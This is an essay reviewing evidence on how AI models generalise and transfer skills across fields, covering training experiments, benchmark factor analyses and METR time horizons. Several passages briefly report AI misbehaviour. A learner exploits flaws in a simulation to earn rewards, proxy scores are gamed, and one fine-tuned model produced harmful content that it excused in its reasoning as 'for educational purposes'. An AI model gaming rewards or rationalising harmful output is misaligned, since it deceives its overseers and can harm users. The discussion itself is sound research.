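The difficulty of generalising is measured by how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. The full formula also gives more weight to tasks that matter more. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program that solves a task, which no method can always do.

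Suppose two systems each start with 100 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at the same task, one after 100 units of experience and the other after 9,900. If intelligence is measured as the standard reached divided by the sum of knowledge and experience, the first system is 50 times as intelligent on this task, because its sum is 200 and the second's is 10,000. But if the first system gets one unit of experience a day and the second gets 200, the first takes 100 days and the second takes about 50.

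The speed of learning depends on both efficiency and the supply of experience, so an inefficient learner can still be fast if it gets enough experience. Goldfeder and colleagues say their proposal is closest to Chollet's, but they measure speed rather than efficiency. Forecasting automation also requires knowing the speed of learning. Efficiency matters most in fields where experience is scarce.

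### One learner, many copies

AI systems differ from human learners in at least three ways that affect this supply.

A developer can train one model on every field, while a person has to choose which fields to study. A doctor who has never studied military history can't borrow an idea from it, but a model trained on texts about both medicine and military history has the material to make the connection. That may not be enough, since the students in the fortress experiment also had both pieces in memory and most of them failed to connect them.

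Copies of an AI model also start with everything the original has learned. If a profession has a million members and each needs 10,000 hours of practice, they spend ten billion hours learning the same things, and the next generation has to do it again. A model that needed 1,000 times as much practice as a person would need ten million hours, but only once, so even a very inefficient learner can need less practice in total than a human profession does.

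Copies of an AI model can share expertise only within limits. What one copy learns at work stays in its notes until a developer trains it into the model, and a law firm or hospital may forbid that. Copies also share mistakes, so a thousand of them may all miss the same thing in a medical case, whereas doctors misjudge cases in different ways and some will notice what others missed.

The third difference is that many copies of an AI can practice in parallel. Suppose each attempt at a task takes ten minutes and ends with a clear result, as when a programmer changes some code and runs a slow set of tests. A person who works 2,000 hours a year gets 12,000 results. A copy that runs day and night gets 52,560, and 10,000 copies get about 526 million. AlphaStar needed roughly 2,500 times as much practice as a human professional to learn StarCraft. If the 10,000 copies learned that inefficiently,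 they would still get the equivalent of about 17 years of full-time human practice in a single year.

This calculation assumes that the copies try usefully different things and pool what they find, and it leaves out the cost of running them. But it shows why a comparison with human careers can badly underestimate how fast AI could improve in fields where tests are quick and cheap.

### Results that take five years

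Running more copies of a model does not shorten the wait for slow results. Suppose a school system wants to find the best way to teach five-year-olds to read, and judges each method by how well the children read at ten. It tries some methods, waits five years, improves them based on the results and waits another five. In ten years it can complete two successive rounds, whether one person is in charge or 10,000 copies of a model are. Starting a new group of children every month would produce a steady flow of results after the first five years, but the school system would still need ten years to see the effects of any changes based on the first results.

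More copies of an AI system can run more trials in each round, and sometimes one round is enough. A teaching method that involves ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible combinations. With 10,000 schools, the system could try every combination in nine or ten schools at once and learn which choices mattered. But a single round can't test an idea prompted by its own results. The schools also have to exist and agree to take part. In fields where cases are rare, such as pandemics or mergers of very large companies, extra copies would have nothing to practise on.

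A model can sometimes learn from existing records instead of waiting for new results. For example, a school district with 20 years of records on teaching and later reading scores has the results of several rounds of teaching and testing, which a model could study in a day. However, it could learn only about methods that the schools had tried and recorded.

Simulation is another way around the delay. It works perfectly for chess and Go because their rules are complete. But Sotala points out that a simulation of people is only as good as the system's existing understanding of them, and that the system needs outside data to check its predictions. Practice in a flawed simulation can even do harm, because the learner may earn rewards by exploiting the flaws. Developers therefore have to fund both the simulation and enough real trials to check it.

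Developers can also use a proxy measure, something they can observe early that usually correlates with the result they want. If the school system tested children's reading at six instead of ten, it could complete ten rounds in a decade instead of two. But a method may raise the early score without helping in the long run.

In medicine, a treatment can improve a proxy for patients' health and still increase deaths. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its main results in 1991, tested whether this saved lives. Of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

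A wide search makes proxies riskier, because it also finds plans that score well by mistake. Suppose 10,000 copies each propose a plan and the developer keeps the one with the best proxy score. If the proxy's errors vary as much as the real quality of the plans, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's apparent advantage will be error. The winner will usually still beat the average plan. But if a plan can raise the proxy score directly, as a school can by drilling pupils for the test, there may be no real gain. Someone has to keep checking the proxy against the slow result, and each check still takes five years.

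### Knowledge that comes only from use

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that delays like these will set the pace across most of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, so they expect very large effects. But they expect those effects to take decades. Their argument is roughly this:

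- AI changes the economy only when people use it, which requires products, users who have learned to work with them, and organisations that have changed to take advantage of them.
- Many of the limits on these later stages lie outside the AI system, so a better model doesn't remove them.
- Therefore the economy will change gradually even if AI improves quickly.

In the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gives the example of factories, which took 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The gains came after they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. New medical treatments face a different kind of limit, because clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years.

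In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Developers can't get the next lessons until people use the current systems, so slow adoption also slows the technology's development. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

Organisations also hold knowledge that no model has learned. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide engineers' work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something they can take responsibility for. They think AI has mainly sped up the building. The other two parts depend on a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

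That result is less surprising given Narayanan's estimate that building was perhaps a third of the work. If building became instant and nothing else changed, each project would take two thirds as long, so output would rise by at most 50%. Deciding and delivering would still be slow, and these bottlenecks would limit the whole process.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects, among other things, that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. This is right as far as AI's abilities go, so forecasters shouldn't treat slow adoption as a sign that models learn slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about the economy, which consists of institutions, so slow adoption is still relevant to it.

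The essay also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people working with AI will keep up with AI alone. In chess, a person working with a computer had stopped adding anything by about 2013, though Kasparov had argued for years that the pair would beat the strongest computer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had already answered that chess is unusual because so much depends on fast calculation. The essay replies with the example of predicting protein structures, where it says people had levelled off at about 40% accuracy and AlphaFold reached about 90%.

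AlphaFold is a strong example of AI passing human experts at something other than fast calculation. But it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out by experiment. It therefore supports the view that AI can go far beyond people in fields where the answers have already been collected, and leaves open how AI would perform in other fields.

Political forecasting will be a fairer test, because the outcomes take a long time to become known. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at it. *AI is not normal technology* cites research in which language models already forecast better than the typical member of the public and were on course to match superforecasters by mid-2027. The prediction would be wrong if models clearly outperformed superforecasters, but not if they only matched them.

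The two sides may disagree less about learning than they seem to. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan says he expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects jobs to then consist of the work nobody has specified, including deciding what to do next. He thinks people are unlikely to hand that work over to AI because of "unknown unknowns". Narayanan and Kapoor add that society can choose to keep people accountable, through law and shared norms, even if the technical barriers disappear.

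That makes part of the limit a choice. A company that lets AI decide and deliver as well as build might undercut its rivals and put pressure on them to follow. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself.

Software is a good place to check whether the bottlenecks in deciding and delivering are easing, because it has few legal barriers and its developers took up AI early. If the number of releases starts to rise nearly as fast as the amount of code, they are easing, and the case for decades of gradual change becomes much weaker.

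## Training experiments: does learning one field help a model in another

Researchers can train a model on one field, test it on others and compare it with a copy that had no such training. These experiments are the closest counterpart to the studies of human transfer, and in one way they are better, because the two copies start out identical and any real difference comes from the training. But researchers seldom know what a model learned in pretraining, so they can't be sure that a field is new to it. Most of the experiments also use open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are probably much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

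### Practising only mathematics

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two open models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, rewarding each correct final answer. The models were Qwen3-14B-Base, which Alibaba had only pretrained, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had also trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
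|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models got better at mathematics, but in science, planning and tool use, one improved and the other got worse. Gemma also learned much less mathematics than Qwen, so it had less to transfer to those fields.

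The problems came from an earlier study with more encouraging results, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025). It tested more than 20 open models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had improved little elsewhere, though models trained by reinforcement learning had improved more than those fine-tuned on worked solutions. To check whether the training method was responsible, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same problems. A larger model wrote the worked solutions, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

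Reinforcement learning raised the model's programming score from 29.7% to 40.6% and its science score from 42.6% to 57.7%, and left its ability to follow instructions intact. Training on worked solutions raised the science score nearly as much, but the programming score fell to 21.9% and the instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index. They divide the average percentage improvement on tests outside mathematics by the average percentage improvement on mathematics tests, then multiply by 100. On other reasoning tasks, the index was about 80 for reinforcement learning and 69 for training on worked solutions. On tasks that need little reasoning, it was 29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for training on worked solutions.

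The index of 80 depends heavily on the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. This sixfold increase accounts for nearly nine tenths of the average improvement. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 54.3% on planning, and with that starting score the index would be about 14. The untrained model may have scored only 10.7% because it often failed to give its answer in the form the marking program expected. If so, much of the apparent transfer was the model learning the answer format.

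### Longer training on worked solutions

The poor result for worked solutions also depends on when training stops. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 solutions and found the same weak transfer after one pass through them. They then continued for eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they had started. Scores rose from 44.1% to 63.3% in science, from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions. The model also became more likely to produce harmful content, which it justified in its reasoning with excuses such as "for educational purposes".

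Training on programming solutions instead raised the model's score in competition mathematics from 14.7% to 60.3%. This was nearly 90% of the gain from training on mathematics solutions, which had raised the score to 66.0%. In the other direction, training on mathematics solutions improved programming about 60% as much as training on programming solutions did. Both effects are much larger than any transfer found in the human experiments.

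However, a stronger model writes the worked solutions, so they can teach a student model more than the subject they cover. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tests a related method, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model corrects them. It reports that students improved at mathematics even when they practised only on programming or science questions, and that the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of field. Some apparent transfer between fields may therefore be the student learning mathematics from its teacher.

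### Fields that need their own data

A model's mathematics is unusually easy to improve by training it in other fields. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 points whichever field the model was trained in. The logic test used "knights and knaves" problems, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. Training on such problems raised the score from 21% to 98%, but training in the other fields raised it only to between 26% and 33%. The puzzle score rose from 2% to 29% with training on puzzles, and to no more than about 6% with training in other fields.

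*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) had found the same division with six fields and models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other fields, but needed training data from the field itself to improve at logic, predicting what a program will do, or reading tables. Training on other fields helped much less on the hardest mathematics and programming tests. Three models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics or science each solved at most 1% of a set of logic-grid puzzles, while a model of the same size trained on all six fields solved 39%. Training on all six fields together worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone.

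These fields all have answers that a program can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains spread to work without such answers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with an answer checker, and another on open-ended chat requests with a **reward model**, a separate network that has learned from people's preferences to score replies. Chat training helped mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. It raised one score from 71.6% to 79.2%, while mathematics training raised it to 79.8%. Mathematics training helped conversation much less. It raised the model's win rate against a reference model from 4.3% to 29.9%, while chat training raised it to 61.2%.

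So training on checkable tasks improved performance on open-ended ones, but by less than half as much as direct practice did. Missing feedback is also fairly easy to supply for chat, because people can usually tell at once which of two replies they prefer. Nobody can build a good reward model for business strategy from such preferences if even experienced people can't tell which strategy will work.

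### Shared methods

One explanation for transfer is that different fields use the same methods, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking each step and going back after a mistake. The best evidence comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions to this game that showed long trial and error. The model's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% in competition mathematics and from 44.1% to 53.0% in science. When they instead trained it on real mathematics problems, with the reasoning removed and only the final explanation kept, it reached 17.0% in competition mathematics and 48.3% in science. Countdown contains no chemistry or physics, so its solutions must have helped in some other way, and the obvious candidates are trying, checking and backtracking. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained far less,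 rising only from 1.7% to 2.3% in competition mathematics.

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) supports this explanation. In all 40 comparisons, models gained more from practice on problems solved by the same method than from practice on problems about the same topic, as Singley and Anderson's theory of shared rules would predict.

The same idea can explain why training sometimes lowers performance on a new task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues treat a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In their theory, reinforcement learning makes the model keep the strategies that training favours, in the same relative proportions, and drop the rest. Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of problems, exhaustive search on 30% and diagrams on 20%, and its training favours algebra and search equally. Afterwards it uses algebra 62.5% of the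 time and search 37.5%. If it treats a new task as similar, its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5% when only search works, but falls from 20% to zero when only diagrams work.

In practice the narrowing was milder. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in 16 attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies could be new, or the untrained model might have used them given more attempts.

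### Skills the model already had

The other explanation is that the model was already capable in the second field, and practice of almost any kind brought out that ability. This is a broad form of the contamination problem, in which the training data don't contain the test questions but do contain a great deal about the field. In the narrow form, the data include the questions or close copies of them, so a high score reflects memory. Researchers can remove such questions from their own training sets, but not from the pretraining data of a model that someone else built.

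Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that mathematics, programming and science improve so readily because pretraining data are full of them. They also point to experiments in which mathematics scores rose even when researchers rewarded answers at random or rewarded wrong ones. The gains were large in Qwen models and much smaller in others. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the skill.

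Some apparent transfer is probably just a model learning to give valid answers more often. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the untrained model scored about 10% on a four-option multiple-choice science test, where guessing would have scored 25%, probably because it often failed to give valid answers. Mathematics practice raised its score to just under 20%, which is still worse than guessing. Starting scores also vary widely between studies. On the same standard mathematics test, Qwen3-4B-Base started at about 40% in Yang and colleagues' study and at 71.6% in Yin and colleagues' study.

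Answer formatting can also hide transfer. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) reports that pretrained models scored almost zero in mathematics after heavy training on programming solutions. But before that training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 62% on the easier mathematics test when the marking program searched the whole response for an answer, and 4% when the program accepted only answers in the required format. The model trained on programming may have kept much of its mathematical ability but stopped giving answers in that format.

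Some gains do seem to come from better reasoning. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on their mathematics test and found that wrong reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while badly formatted answers were never more than 1.8%. These results don't show whether the model learned to reason better or was already able to.

To test whether practice lets a model solve new problems, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared models before and after practice, allowing 1,024 attempts per problem. On a 2024 mathematics competition, practice doubled Qwen's success on a single attempt, from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%. Practice made correct answers more frequent without widening the range of problems the model could solve. On a planning task called BoxNet, where almost every attempt failed before practice, mathematics practice raised the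 share solved at least once from 34% to 51%. The method is limited because a model given so many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck.

### What a clean experiment would need

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to pretrain a model on data that excludes the target field, say accounting. One copy would then train on another field, such as law, while a second copy would get the same amount of training on only the required answer format. Both would then learn accounting, and the researcher would count how many examples each needed to reach a given standard. If the law-trained copy needed fewer, learning law would have made accounting easier to learn. Repeating the experiment with accounting included in pretraining would show how much of the usual transfer depends on earlier exposure.

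Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested part of this question in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that had the same structure in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. Pretraining covered one setting fully but included only the simplest problems from the other. The researchers varied the number of these simple problems, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on both settings.

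Reinforcement learning failed to extend the skill to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-step problems in that setting. If large models behave the same way, further training can extend a skill to fields that people have written about even briefly, but extending it to fields that nobody has written about is much harder.

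Yang and colleagues come closest to testing whether learning one field makes the next easier to learn, as the strong reading of the fast-automation argument requires. They trained models on one field and then a second, and compared their scores in the second field with those of models trained only on that field. Scores were higher in five of the 12 combinations and lower in seven, and about one point lower on average. The largest gain was 2.5 points, in science after mathematics. This is evidence against the strong reading, but it comes from one small model with short training, and it measures final scores rather than learning speed.

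Pretraining experiments give better support for the strong reading. Hassid and colleagues trained some models only on worked mathematics solutions, with no pretraining. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 29.0% on four competitions, compared with 44.8% for a fully pretrained one. A third version was first trained on a sample of general web text, less than a thousandth of the usual amount, and reached 42.2%. A little general text therefore made the same mathematics training much more effective, although web text also contains some mathematics. The smallest model did slightly worse with the added web text.

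### Specialised systems against general ones

If broad training helps everywhere, general models should overtake specialised ones. In the best-known example, OpenAI built a model called o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Engineers designed a strategy by hand for choosing among the model's many candidate solutions. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-ioi scored 213 points in 2024 with 50 submissions and 362 with 10,000; a gold medal required about 360. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model, which passed the gold threshold with 50 submissions and no hand-made strategy. It had learned for itself to test its solutions.

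However, o3 was also a newer model with much more reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that more training beat hand-made rules, but it doesn't show that practice in other fields made o3 a better programmer. Specialised methods remained useful for people with less powerful models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold on the 2025 contest with an open general model by generating many programs, grouping those that behaved alike and ranking the groups. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes another gold-level system, which was trained specifically for contests and repeatedly corrects its own answers.

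General models had already beaten specialized ones on some tests in finance and medicine. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained its own language model, BloombergGPT, largely on financial documents, and within months researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several financial tests. Google's Med-PaLM 2, tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 by prompting it carefully, without training it further on medicine.

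More recent comparisons suggest that field-specific training mostly adds facts. *MedMeta* (2026) compares Google's medical model MedGemma with its general-purpose counterpart at writing the conclusions of medical reviews. MedGemma did better from memory, but the difference disappeared when both models had the source documents. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically tuned model did worse on a test of medical jargon than the general version and was more overconfident. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports average scores of 37.3% for 24 general models and 25.0% for four science models on questions about experimental evidence, though this compares different models rather than two versions of the same one.

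In 2026, models tuned for some narrow tasks still outperform leading general models on them. One such task is relation extraction, which means finding statements such as "this person works for that company" in text and labelling them from a fixed list. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that a tuned model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.82 across seven tests, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), leading general models trailed a tuned local model by 15 to 20 points at sorting documents into 51 subcategories. GPT-5 also gave category names that were not on the list.

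In both cases the tuned model had learned someone's conventions, such as where one category ends and the next begins, which even a clever new employee would need to learn. The security model's lead was smaller on real documents, at 7.4 points. The result can also depend on which model the tuned one is compared with. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compares models at detecting anxiety in social media posts. A tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846.

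### Learning on the job

Employees pick up such conventions as they work. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models can't do this, and that this inability is a major obstacle to replacing workers. He thought people are valuable largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played either. He expected AI to be able to learn on the job as easily as a person around 2032. He also thought solving the problem would have enormous effects, because copies of one model could work in every job and pool what they learned.

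Researchers call this ability **continual learning**. The obvious approach is to keep adjusting the model's weights as it works, but new training can erase old skills. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. Training on old and new material together reduces the loss in some cases, but this is easier for a developer preparing a new version than for a model in the middle of a job. Hassid and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, in which developers notice a missing ability, collect data for it, retrain the model and release an update. They want models to do this themselves by finding data, building practice tasks and retraining.

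Researchers made more progress in 2026 with written notes. *Trace2Skill* (2026) describes a system that turns records of a model's attempts into reusable guidance without changing the model's weights. Guidance from Qwen models' attempts at spreadsheet tasks also helped Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In mathematics, guidance based on 400 questions improved results on new questions, including those from a 2026 competition, and lessons from failures were the most dependable. This partly answers Patel, because what a model learns can now outlast the session and be passed directly to other models, which is hard to do with an employee's experience.

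But these tasks had clear right answers, so the system could check which attempts had failed. Notes are also incomplete, which may be why GPT-6 Astra did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software also preserved its reasoning. After six months of processing a company's invoices, a model may be able to write down which supplier always invoices late, but it will struggle to explain in notes how to recognise an invoice that looks wrong. The company could train its own model to do this, as with the security documents, if it has kept enough examples and someone has marked which invoices were in fact wrong.

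## Test scores across fields

Training experiments cover a few models at a time, whereas developers and independent testers have published scores for hundreds of models in dozens of fields. These scores can show whether models that do well in one field tend to do well in others, and whether models have improved at the same pace in different fields, but not why a model improved.

### One factor behind most scores

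The simplest model that psychologists use for human test scores also works for AI. It splits each score into two parts:

score on a test = loading × general capability + remainder

Scores and general capability are both measured in standard deviations from the average. As in the human studies, a test's loading is its correlation with the common factor. The remainder is everything specific to that model on that test, such as extra training in the field.

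Suppose a coding test has a loading of 0.9 on general capability. General capability then accounts for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the variance in coding scores. The other 19% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.44, the square root of 0.19, so two models with the same general capability would typically differ by about half a standard deviation on this test.

Averaging that percentage over all the tests shows how much of the whole data set one factor accounts for. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models, with every loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives 79.4%, and reports that only the first factor was larger than expected from random data of the same shape. Krakauer found 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models, compared with the 40% to 60% usually attributed to g in people.

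The result depends on the choice of tests. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and code. In a slightly different set, he found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge.

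Epoch AI used a more varied collection of tests, including computer games, video and office work, and found that the first component captured only about half the variance. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, so Epoch AI had to estimate the rest, which may also have affected the result.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns this common factor into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calculates from 41 benchmarks. Few of these benchmarks have been in use long enough to cover both old and new models. Old tests become too easy for new models, and new tests are too hard for old ones.

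Researchers can compare models that took different tests by linking the tests through models that took both. Suppose models A and B score 60% and 90% on an easy test, and models B and C score 20% and 50% on a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B outscored A and C outscored B, so C ranks above A. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The curve is roughly straight in the middle and flat near the lowest and highest possible scores.

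Epoch AI finds that the index predicts models' scores well. The median correlation between the index and a single benchmark is 0.90, though the lowest is 0.46. These correlations arise partly because Epoch AI calculates the index from the same benchmarks. The method also assumes a single scale, so a high index shows that a model does well on average but gives little information about any particular field. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics.

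### Why a common factor doesn't prove transfer

Much of the correlation between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's example is a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

On the coding test with a loading of 0.9, general capability explains 81% of the variance across all models. If a customer compares only the leading models of one season, and the standard deviation of their general capability is a fifth as large while the rest of the variation in scores stays the same, general capability explains only about 15% of the variance. This effect, called range restriction, also complicates hiring studies. Because of it, a strong common factor across several years of models is a poor guide to which current model will be best at tax law.

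Newer models differ from older ones in ways that would raise all their scores even if gains in one field did not carry over to others. They are usually larger or trained with more computing power, and their developers train them on more text about every field. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the first component in such test-score data is probably largely a proxy for model size. Developers also collect specialised data for many fields at once, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where they pay for each gain separately.

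After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found a second, weaker component. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude", because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since the component was only borderline significant.

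A better test would take a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and check whether scores on it rise with general capability. If they did, the common factor would include some ability that extends beyond the trained fields. Epoch AI suggests this test, but outsiders seldom know whether a skill is new to a model. Selection is also a problem, because new benchmarks get more attention when the leading models do badly on them.

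### How to measure a time horizon

A common factor does not measure how close a model is to doing a job. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by comparing models with working professionals. A model's 50% **time horizon** is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

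1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and average about five years of experience. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

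The curve has this formula, in which t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is a slope that METR estimates from the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by e^β. The average slope in METR's original tests was about 0.6, so each doubling divided the odds by about 1.8. At that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes.

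A model with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours, because models finish tasks much faster than people do. Its chance of success can also be far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could rely on GPT-5 for the first group, but would need more than the horizon to identify those tasks.

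### How reliable the hours are

The method treats each task's human completion time as exact, although it often comes from a few people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, which widened the range of plausible horizons for each model by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the completion times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

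The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%. If every human completion time is too short by a factor of 2.3, horizons of one, two and four hours become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, but they still double at the same rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have given the longest tasks to its best people. A task that takes them eight hours might take a typical professional 16, in which case METR would be underestimating how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

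Estimates also become unreliable when a model can do nearly all the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few tasks that long, and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

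A deeper problem is that equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

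This may explain part of the acceleration METR noticed in 2024, when leading models were reaching the end of that easy stretch. It does not explain more recent growth, because Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily above 30 minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and in *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 174. The 24-point gap between the last two isn't necessarily a larger gain in what AI can do than the 20-point gap between the first two. Each degree of warming in a litre of water takes about the same amount of heat, but nobody has established anything similar for points on the index. The size of a point depends on the shape of the curve that Epoch AI chose. Epoch AI's charts convert an index value into expected scores on each benchmark, which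 are easier to interpret, but a rise from 40% to 60% on a test still has no fixed economic value.

The same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. If a model's index rises by a fixed number of points each year while its time horizon doubles several times, charts of both may be correct. A forecaster can't tell from the shape of either chart alone how much more work AI can take over.

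### Different fields, different horizons
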